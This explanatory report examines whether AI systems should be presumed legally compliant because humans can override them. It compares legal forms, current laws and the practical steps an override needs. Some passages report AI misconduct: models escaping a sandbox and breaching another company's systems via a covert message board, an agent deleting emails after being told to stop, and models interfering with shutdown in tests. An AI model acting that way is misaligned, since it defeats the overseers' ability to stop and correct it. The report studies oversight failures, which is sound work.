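# Should AI systems be presumed compliant because a human can override them?

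## What an override, a presumption and a safe harbor are

AI systems now make or prepare many decisions that people used to make, such as which benefit claims to pay or when a car should brake. Lawmakers who worry about mistakes often want a human to be able to step in. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. Some laws and proposals go further and give a company fewer other duties, or a better chance of winning in court, if a human can override its system. Whether this is good policy depends on whether companies respond by building overrides that actually prevent harm.

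An override is any way for a human to stop an AI system, take over from it, or reject or reverse its output. Two organizations usually share responsibility for the override: the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

### Four kinds of override

The simplest override stops the system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the red button beside an escalator as the base case for a legal theory of stopping. Anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the button, and pressing it generally makes riders safer, though a sudden halt can injure people. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its escalator buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Stopping also helps only if it leaves the machine in a safe state, meaning that it causes no further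 harm once stopped. An escalator is normally safe at rest, but a chemical plant that loses power in mid-reaction may not be, so its operators have to shut it down in a set order.

A veto blocks an action before it takes effect. One shopping assistant might fill a basket and wait for the customer to approve the payment. Another might pay after ten minutes unless the customer objects, so it would buy everything in the basket if the customer fell asleep. Both let the customer refuse, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the human's role differs in kind. They call an approval requirement a "gate", because nothing happens without the human, and a veto window a "switch", because the system goes ahead by default and the human can only divert it.

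Taking over means that a human does the system's job, as when a driver grabs the wheel of a car that is steering itself. This is harder than pressing a button, because the driver has to know what the car was doing and be ready to drive. Sometimes there is no time to take over. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. A human can still influence it by setting the braking thresholds in advance.

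The last kind is review after the decision, such as when a bank employee reconsiders a loan that an AI system refused. Perez points out that a person who contests a loan or a grade wants someone to revisit that decision and has no interest in halting the model. A successful appeal corrects one refusal but may leave the fault that caused it in place. Halting makes sense when the model errs systematically, because it prevents new wrongful refusals, though it doesn't help the people the bank has already turned away.

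### Legal forms, from a duty to an exemption

Lawmakers can attach very different consequences to the same override. This section covers five legal forms, ordered from least to most protective of the company. Four of them have counterparts in one US mortgage rule, which the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, explained in a 2016 guide for small lenders.

Under a plain duty, the law requires a system to have an override, but building one does not count toward compliance with any other duty. In court, whoever alleges a breach ordinarily has to prove it. The mortgage rule starts from a plain duty, which requires a lender to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay. A borrower who proves that the lender failed to make that judgment can recover, among other things, up to three years of finance charges and fees.

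An affirmative defense, if proved, can let a defendant win, wholly or in part, even with no answer to the claimant's evidence, according to the textbook chapter *Affirmative Defenses to Negligence*. For example, a climbing gym might prove that an injured customer knowingly accepted the risk of a fall. The defendant bears the burden of proof, so a company that relied on its override would have to prove that it had one and that it met any other conditions the law set.

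Under a presumption of compliance, a company has less to prove, because the court treats the duty as met once the company establishes a stated fact. If the presumption is rebuttable, the other side can defeat it with evidence, though how hard that is depends on the details. *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* sets the default in American federal courts. The party facing the presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion, the task of convincing the court in the end, stays with whoever had it originally. A person suing a company normally has both burdens anyway, so a presumption of compliance may change little under this default. It matters more where a statute shifts the burdens, where a company would otherwise have to prove to a regulator that its system is safe, or where the rule narrows what counts as a rebuttal.

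The mortgage rule favors "qualified mortgages", which avoid certain risky features such as interest-only payments and terms over thirty years. If such a loan has a high interest rate, the borrower can rebut the presumption only by showing that, given what the lender knew at the time, the mortgage and other debts left too little income to live on. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, describes a borrower who wins because the lender should have known that too little income would be left.

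A safe harbor protects anyone who follows specified conduct from some or all liability or enforcement. In its conclusive form, the protection holds even if evidence shows that the company fell short of the underlying duty. Qualified mortgages at ordinary interest rates have this protection. The borrower can still argue that the loan was not a qualified mortgage, for example because the lender miscalculated the borrower's debts and they exceeded the permitted 43 percent of income. But if the loan fits the definition, the claim fails even if the lender behaved irresponsibly.

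The word "presumption" in a statute can mean either of these two forms. The regulator CFPB (2013) noted in its final rule that Congress gave qualified mortgages a presumption of compliance without specifying whether it was conclusive or rebuttable, and the regulator used both. A company also doesn't break the law just by staying outside a safe harbor. OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, has said that an arrangement may still be legal if it fits none of the safe harbors from the law against kickbacks in health care.

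An exemption takes a system outside the law, so no duty arises. For example, loans that housing finance agencies make directly to consumers are exempt from the mortgage rule, and they stay exempt even if they are sold to a lender that would not have qualified for the exemption. The borrowers have no claim under the rule, even if the agency was careless in judging whether they could repay. The only thing left to prove is that the loan belongs to the exempt class.

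### The sample rule in a benefits office

This report tests a hypothetical rule, the "sample rule," under which courts and regulators presume that an AI system meets the law's safety duties if an authorized human can interrupt it. Like the mortgage statute, the sample rule leaves open whether the presumption is rebuttable.

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system from a software firm. Every night the system compares recipients' files with employers' payroll data and cuts off payments to anyone who seems to earn too much. Each caseworker's screen has a "pause" button that halts further cut-offs. One Monday an employer sends a file that lists every wage twice, and over the next four nights the system cuts off 300 families who were entitled to their money, before someone finally presses pause on Friday. A mother who could not pay her rent sues the firm and the office for breach of their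 safety duties. What each side has to prove depends on the legal form the lawmaker chose.

| Legal form | What the firm and the office must prove | What the mother must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an override | Nothing at the outset | That the system had no working pause, or that they breached another safety duty |
| Affirmative defense | That caseworkers could pause the system, plus any other condition of the defense | That they breached a safety duty; she still loses if they prove a complete defense |
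| Rebuttable presumption | That an authorized caseworker could pause the system | That they breached a safety duty all the same, with evidence the rule accepts |
| Conclusive safe harbor | That an authorized caseworker could pause the system | That no authorized caseworker could; no other evidence of a breach helps |
| Exemption | That the system belongs to the exempt class | That it does not; otherwise she has no claim under this law |

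An inspector could watch a caseworker press the office's pause button and see the cut-offs stop. The office therefore had nominal controllability, which means that an override exists and someone can demonstrate it to an inspector, whether or not it would prevent harm in use. Effective controllability, which the office lacked, means that the people in charge would in practice notice a problem and stop or correct it before serious harm.

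Perez's framework helps to identify what was missing by separating four questions about any stop: what people can technically interrupt, who may do so, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The office has good answers to the first two, since the button halts the cut-offs and every caseworker may press it. But suppose that caseworkers see only a nightly total, and that no one has told them what total should alarm them. Suppose too that the families, who know at once that something is wrong, can reach only a call center with no line to the caseworkers. The button would then be practically useless. Even pressing it promptly on Tuesday morning would not have restored the payments that the system had cut off overnight. The office needs a different override for that, a quick review of decisions already made.

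Baum and Laux define a human overseer by a similar standard. The overseer must be "systematically prepared" and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, to substantially reduce the risks. They concede that "substantially" is hard to pin down, because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough. Effective controllability is also hard to pin down, because an inspector can observe a button but has to estimate what a group of caseworkers would do under difficult conditions.

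Even an escalator can have one kind of controllability without the other. Perez describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Riders had a stop button within reach both times. Two incidents can't show that the campaign caused the faster response, since riders may have learned about the buttons from news of the death.

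### The best reason on each side

The best reason for the sample rule is that it gives companies a clear and cheap way to comply, and so a motive to build an override. Testing whether oversight works is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they catch its errors and override it correctly. Such studies need trained researchers, may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff, and may reveal little about a different workplace. The paper argues that a vague standard is no better, because it leaves small firms unsure whether they comply and lets almost any arrangement pass. The CFPB likewise told small lenders that its presumption gave them "more certainty about potential liability". As for the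 motive to build an override, Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent and the system acted physically or autonomously, people usually lacked the technical means to stop it. Collections of reported harms tend to leave out systems that somebody stopped in time, so the 80 percent does not measure how often stops fail. But in many of these incidents people had no button to press, and a legal reward for installing one might have helped.

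The best reason against the rule is that it is much easier to show that a system has a button than that someone controls it. Langer and colleagues imagine an auditor ticking off a checklist with an item worded much like "There is a stop button", and they warn that auditors using such lists may assume compliance without ensuring that oversight works. The software firm can install a pause button once and show it to every inspector. Training caseworkers to recognize a bad night, and giving them the time and information to do so, costs the office money every year and brings no further benefit under the sample rule. A veto has the same weakness. Baum and Laux observe that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without real judgment, is a necessary part of the process and still does not oversee it. If the benefits office had required such a click before each cut-off, a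 tired caseworker could have approved all 300, and the office could still have cited the click in court as another override.

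## What current AI rules say about human override

None of the rules in the table below contains the sample rule. They differ in what a company gains by putting a human in charge. California's privacy regulations lift some duties entirely, and a US Defense Department directive exempts certain weapons from a senior review. The EU, South Korea and Colorado mostly treat human oversight or review as a duty a company owes to other people. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to shut down their systems, without giving them legal protection in return.

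| Rule | What a human override or reviewer changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | Some duties never arise if a qualified person is involved in the decision | Existing users must comply by January 1, 2027 |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Some defensive weapons under an operator's supervision skip a senior review | Current version issued in January 2023 |
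| EU AI Act | Nothing on its own, because oversight is one duty among several | High-risk duties begin on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Oversight is one duty among several | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | People can ask for a review that meets a legal definition | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Nothing, because the ability to shut down is itself the duty | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |

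### Rules that ask less when a human is involved

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They apply to businesses that use the technology to make significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. These businesses must tell people beforehand, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain on request how they used the technology in their case.

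These duties depend on a definition. The technology counts only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations set three tests for involvement:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyzes the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
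- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Suppose a lender uses software to score loan applicants, and its employees then decide who gets a loan. If the employees pass all three tests, the software falls outside the definition, and these rules don't require the lender to give applicants notice, an opt-out or an explanation. The rest of the state's privacy law still applies.

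Earlier drafts would have covered this lender. The version that the agency opened for comment in November 2024 also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the human used as a key factor. The employees' skill and independence made no difference under that wording. Businesses objected that the definition covered too much ordinary software, and the agency dropped the phrase in 2025. Companies can now avoid the rules by putting a qualifying reviewer into every decision.

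California requires much more than the sample rule does. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on 300 cut-offs without reading the files would fail the second test. Real analysis of every loan application is expensive, so a lender that took the tests seriously might find it cheaper to send the notices. But the lender itself judges whether its employees pass, and the tests don't measure how many errors the employees catch. An applicant who never receives a notice may not know there was a score to question. The regulator would then have to find weak reviews without the complaints that usually reveal them.

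The same regulations also contain a smaller exemption for human review. A business that remains under the rules need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who considers their evidence and has the authority to overturn the decision. The business must still give notice and explanations, so people know they can appeal. Europe's general data protection law, New York City's hiring law and US rules on clinical software also make some duties depend on how much a human decides.

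The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 applies a similar idea to weapons that can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The 2023 version waives this review for several classes of weapon, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets.

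The directive calls a weapon operator-supervised if its operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This definition is demanding, because a stop control that worked too slowly would not meet it. Yet the exempted weapons are the ones that leave an operator the least time to think. A ship's defensive gun, for example, may have to deal with several missiles within seconds. The exemption therefore probably depends as much on the narrow defensive use as on the operator, and the weapon must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

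### Oversight as one duty among several in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives a company much less credit for involving a human. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate. Others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, policing, credit and public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make the systems accurate, among other duties. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

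That last duty is in *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, which lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it;
- interpret the output correctly;
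- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The benefits office's pause button would help meet the last item but not the first, because the caseworkers see only a nightly total. Under the act, then, a stop button is part of oversight but cannot replace the rest.

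Article 14 leaves providers considerable discretion, however. The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A software firm could supply a button and leave the benefits office to train caseworkers and give them enough time. The requirements are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work where it would be disproportionate.

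South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires companies that offer what it calls "high-impact" AI to provide for human management and supervision. Their other duties include planning for risks and protecting users.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. Paragraph 70 explains that a system's class depends on its intended purpose. Software that decides who gets benefits has the same purpose whether or not a caseworker can overrule it, so human involvement does not affect its classification. The AI Act requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk.

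Paragraph 71 deals with an exception. *Article 6*, also on the European Commission's site, lets a provider exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. According to the draft guidelines, the human's role can help show that the system's task is this limited, but a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the guidelines, quotes the same words to companies classifying their systems.

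In the guidelines' examples, software that scans visa files, sorts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify for the exemption. It could not if it labeled documents "useful" or "less useful", because those labels shape what the official reads. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but software that recommends how to decide the case is not. That system remains high-risk even though the officer can reject the recommendation. The classification depends on how far the system influences the decision, and a right to overrule it does not remove that influence.

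Human review does help a provider under one of the four conditions. Once a person has finished an assessment, a system may compare it with earlier ones, such as a teacher's grades with the teacher's usual pattern. The comparison may lead someone to change the original decision, but only after "proper human review". The European Commission reads "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer must weigh the evidence behind the original decision as well as the system's output. The system must also give information about the discrepancy, not just flag it.

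The benefits software firm might also split its product into three modules, which match payroll records, calculate overpayments and draft the letters, and argue that each does something minor. Under the draft guidelines, regulators would assess the modules as a single system if together they influence individual decisions. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The benefits software would probably be ineligible for that reason alone, because it uses personal data to evaluate each recipient's economic situation.

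A provider judges for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, much as a California business judges its own reviewers. Unlike the California business, the European provider has to write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and penalize a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties.

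The European Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, more than three months after the act's deadline. It invited comments until July 23 and still labeled the guidelines a draft on its website in September. Final guidelines would give the Commission's interpretation of the act, but courts could still disagree with it.

The duties also do not apply yet. An amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, Article 14 does not oblige the benefits office's supplier to provide any oversight measures. The rules for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

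### A presumption based on a European standard

The AI Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if the system conforms to a harmonized standard, which is a European technical standard that the EU's Official Journal has cited for this purpose. A human override does not by itself qualify a system for this presumption. *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

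The sample rule has no such limit, so a pause button would create a presumption of compliance with every safety duty. Under the European rules, a company that followed a standard on human oversight would be presumed to meet only the oversight duty in Article 14. It would still have to show in some other way that its data were good enough and its system accurate. The European presumption is also not conclusive, since authorities can act against a system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk.

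Most of the standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's research service describes the delays in its briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, are still in development.

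The oversight standard has at least reached a public draft. The German standards body DIN released *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on August 7 and accepted comments until October 7. The published table of contents suggests that the standard covers much more than whether a system has a stop button. Its clauses address how quickly people need to react, overload, what to do when a human cannot intervene in real time, testing for automation bias, and bringing a system to a safe state. It also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event.

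If the final standard keeps these clauses and words them strictly, the benefits office's arrangement would have trouble meeting it. The supplier would have to consider how fast a caseworker must react to a bad payroll file and whether an alert should prompt the caseworker to check it. A clause on testing for automation bias achieves little if a provider can satisfy it with a written statement that overseers have been warned, and much more if it requires studies of overseers at work, like those Langer and colleagues describe. A presumption of compliance makes the wording more important, because a company that meets a weak standard would also have an advantage in any later dispute about oversight.

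### Colorado's definition of a good review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) tries to specify in the law itself what makes a human review worth having. The bill became law on May 14 and rewrites an AI act the state passed in 2024. The new version applies to decisions from January 1, 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits.

Unlike in California, a system remains covered by the law when a human is added to the decision. The act covers technology that guides or assists a human decision if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The lender whose employees consult a risk score would therefore be covered even if they analyzed every application carefully. A tool that only summarizes or organizes information for a human falls outside the act, unless it produces a score, recommendation or other inference that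 materially influences the decision. The European Commission draws a similar line between preparing for a decision and shaping it.

When such a system contributes to a bad outcome, the person affected can ask the deployer for "meaningful human review". The deployer must choose a reviewer with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the system's purpose and limitations and the main reasons for its output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

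Each of these conditions addresses a way a review can be empty. Primary evidence is one example. If the mother in the benefits office asked for a review, an employee who only reread the system's summary would see an income that was too high and might confirm the cut-off. An employee who looked at her payslips would notice that the system had counted every wage twice. Access to the system's main reasons would also help, because the employee would know to check the wages first.

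The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to enforce. A reviewer who upholds 98 out of 100 decisions may be deferring to the machine, or the machine may have been right 98 times. It is hard to tell which unless someone independently checks which decisions were wrong. The act doesn't require such a check or set a minimum rate of reversals. It requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance, which might let an investigator see whether reviewers opened the evidence.

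The right to review also has practical limits. Only people who ask for a review get one, and deployers owe it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives a company with many refusals and few staff an argument for offering less. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties, so the mother could not sue under it for a poor review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

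The 2024 act had offered companies more legal protection. It required them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and a company that carried out the act's listed duties got a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care. The act also gave a company an affirmative defense, often loosely called a safe harbor, if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST.

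The 2026 act drops both protections, but it also drops the general duty of reasonable care that the presumption helped companies to meet, so Colorado's law did not simply become stricter. The remaining duties are more specific: to give notice, explain decisions, correct data and offer review. Under the act, compliance is no defense to a breach of any other law, so a lender with an excellent review process can still lose a discrimination case.

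Lawmakers kept one very generous presumption, for insurers. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms in insurance is deemed to comply with the new act in its insurance business. The wording requires only that the insurer be subject to those rules, not that it follow them. This presumption does not concern override, but it rests on a fact that is easy to prove and only loosely connected with good conduct. The act also allows the attorney general to add presumptions about when a system materially influences a decision. A rule that presumed no material influence wherever a human signs off would bring Colorado close to California's position.

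### A duty to be able to shut down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) concerns much larger systems than a benefits office would buy. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. A draft from ten days earlier covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices. The draft applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

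Under the draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would write rules that require these companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the system from producing output;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Under the draft, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or switching customers to an earlier version. These steps matter where a hospital or power company depends on the system and a sudden shutdown would be unsafe. The Secretary would have to take the risk to critical infrastructure into account.

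The draft also specifies who can order the use of the switch and on what grounds. The Secretary could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control more generally, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for deaths or financial losses. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

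A company that violated the act would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, for instance by ignoring a shutdown order. The draft does not presume that a company with a working switch has met any other safety duty. At most, the company's good-faith efforts to comply with the act could reduce a penalty.

After a company confirmed that it had carried out an order, the Secretary would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection, data from the system or some other forensic review. This would check whether the override had worked, but only after an emergency, and the draft does not require a drill beforehand. The Secretary could investigate a company at any time and would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which might recommend drills. But a company could still maintain its switch for years without trying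 it under realistic conditions.

The draft's leniency toward small faults makes this gap worse. A minor violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a company that tests its switch regularly, since it can report and repair a fault without fear of a fine. But a company that never tests could have a broken switch for years and still get the full 30 days once an emergency revealed it. A mandatory drill would start the 30 days much earlier, while there was still time to repair the switch.

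## What has to happen for an override to stop harm

An override can fail even when its switch works. The benefits office's pause button was in perfect order on all four nights when the system wrongly cut off families. For an override to prevent harm, seven things have to happen:

1. The problem becomes visible.
2. Someone is watching.
3. That person understands the problem.
4. They have the authority to stop the system and are willing to bear the cost.
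5. They act in time.
6. The command takes effect everywhere the system runs.
7. The system ends in a safe state.

An inspector who presses the button and sees the cut-offs stop has tested only part of the sixth step.

### Where each step can fail

People can respond only to problems that leave some sign. The caseworkers' nightly total would have risen after the payroll error, so an alert caseworker might have asked why. But if the system had confused recipients who share a name, and cut off twenty families instead of the twenty it should have, the total would have looked normal. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, compare the tools that overseers need to a speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver's senses can. An inspector could check whether caseworkers have such a tool by feeding the system a known error and looking at what appears on their screens.

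Someone also has to be monitoring the system. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several AI models when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company had improved the software with the incident in mind. An inspector who saw the software running on another project could easily have assumed that it also covered these tests.

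The same incident shows how people can see a problem without understanding it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, despite restrictions meant to prevent both. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board. Their staff repaired and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Information about the warning signs did not get from the people who saw them to the people who could stop the tests.

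Even someone who understands the problem may lack the power to stop the system. Duffus and May (2026) point out in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that banks generally get their AI from vendors, who often hold the power to take it offline. A bank can name a manager as the system's owner, but the manager has no real authority unless the contract grants it.

Authority to switch off a system is also of little use when the organization depends on that system. If a bank cannot collect debts or process loans without the model, its managers may refuse to switch it off, and Duffus and May write that the switch then "exists only on paper". They advise banks to plan and test a fallback, such as manual processing. In a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, the compliance company that employs both writers, about 72 percent named either shutdown procedures or reporting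 AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose shutdown procedures.

The person who can pause the system may also have a reason not to. A caseworker who pauses it over a false alarm has to explain the backlog, whereas one who leaves it running can blame the software for any harm. An inspector might learn more by asking what happened to the last person who paused the system than by testing the pause button again.

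Next, the human has to act in time. Pausing the system on Friday was the right decision, but by then it had cut off 300 families.

A command given in time can still fail to reach the system, or the system may not obey it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. The agent started deleting emails instead. It carried on after Yue sent a message from a phone telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer it was using. A message asking an agent to stop works only if the agent complies. Ending the program on the computer doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation in the same way, though some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

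Stopping one copy of a system doesn't necessarily stop the others. If the benefits system has a backup server that starts automatically whenever the main one goes down, shutting down only the main server could move the cut-offs to the backup. A company that runs an agent on another firm's model can take the agent offline and revoke its credentials, but the provider still controls the underlying model, as Goryachev (2026) notes in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*. An inspector would need a list of every place the system runs and who can stop it there.

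Finally, the system has to stop in a safe state. An agent moving customer records to a new database might delete the old copies before it finishes writing the new ones, and stopping it at that moment could lose the records. A demonstration on an idle system would not reveal this problem, because no work would be half-finished.

### Why a nearly perfect button may work half the time

A simple calculation shows how much the human steps matter. Suppose that, when something goes wrong, the chance that someone notices is 0.9. If they notice, the chance that they decide in time is 0.7. If they decide in time, the chance that they are willing to act is 0.8, and if they act, the chance that the stop works is 0.99. The chance that the override prevents the harm is then:

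0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50

The figures are invented, but they show where improvements would help most.

| Change to the override | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| The button never fails | 50% |
| The chance of noticing rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 55% |
| The chance of being willing to act rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 59% |
| The chance of deciding in time rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 64% |

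Making the button perfect adds less than one percentage point, yet the button is the only part of the calculation that the sample rule covers.

Each number has to be estimated for cases where the earlier steps succeeded. It would be wrong to use the rate at which caseworkers decide promptly on ordinary nights, because the nights with serious problems may also be the confusing ones. Adding a second caseworker might not help much, because two people looking at the same uninformative total will probably miss the same problems.

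An override that works half the time can still be well worth having. Suppose the benefits system cuts off 75 of the 300 families each night, and the caseworkers have a fresh 50 percent chance of stopping it each morning. On average, it would cut off about 140 families instead of 300. This calculation is optimistic, since caseworkers who don't know what to look for on Tuesday probably won't know on Wednesday. But repeated chances to intervene can make up for some human failures, provided the harm builds up gradually.

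### Definitions that include the human

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer, and the power to intervene is only one of them. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

The caseworkers had causal power over future cut-offs but lacked the necessary knowledge. Self-control could fail if a caseworker were too exhausted after a double shift to act on a suspicion. A manager whose bonus depended on reducing payments might meet the first three conditions and still have the wrong intentions. The sample rule requires only some causal power.

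Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control means acting before or while a system runs, to prevent a failure. Oversight mostly means reviewing what has happened, or governing the system from a distance, so that people can detect failures, repair the damage and keep them from happening again. The pause button is a means of control, and the mother's appeal against her cut-off is a form of oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only when it leads to control, as when an alarm prompts someone to press pause.

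Manheim and Homewood also draw on control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots. Early work in that field found that controlling a system requires knowing how it behaves and getting enough feedback from it. Engineers can specify every relevant condition for a fuel pump in advance. Manheim and Homewood argue that nobody can do this for an AI system whose surroundings change or whose range of actions has no clear limit, at least until researchers develop much better ways to model such systems. Someone able to exercise real judgment therefore has to keep watching the system.

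In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) distinguish mathematically between a system that shuts down when told, which they call obedient, and one whose shutdown prevents harm. An obedient system can still hurt people. The human may not order a shutdown when one is needed, perhaps because the system has left them badly informed, or the system may already have done something that makes shutting down harmful. Their stronger standard, "shutdown instructability", therefore also requires that the human order a shutdown when one is needed and that the shutdown be safe. They prove that a system that meets this standard avoids harming its user.

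The proof depends on assumptions about the human as well as the machine. The escalator at Davis station would have stopped on command, but nobody gave the command for more than twenty minutes. An engineer can test in a laboratory whether a machine responds to a command, but whether people will give it in time depends on the workplace, so a provider can't guarantee that for every customer.

### How carefully people supervise AI agents

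Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Developers record what their users do, and some agents request permission many times an hour. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was originally set to require the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. These requests are gates in Baum and Laux's sense, because the command or change doesn't go ahead until the user agrees.

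In March, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they don't accept everything it proposes.

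To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

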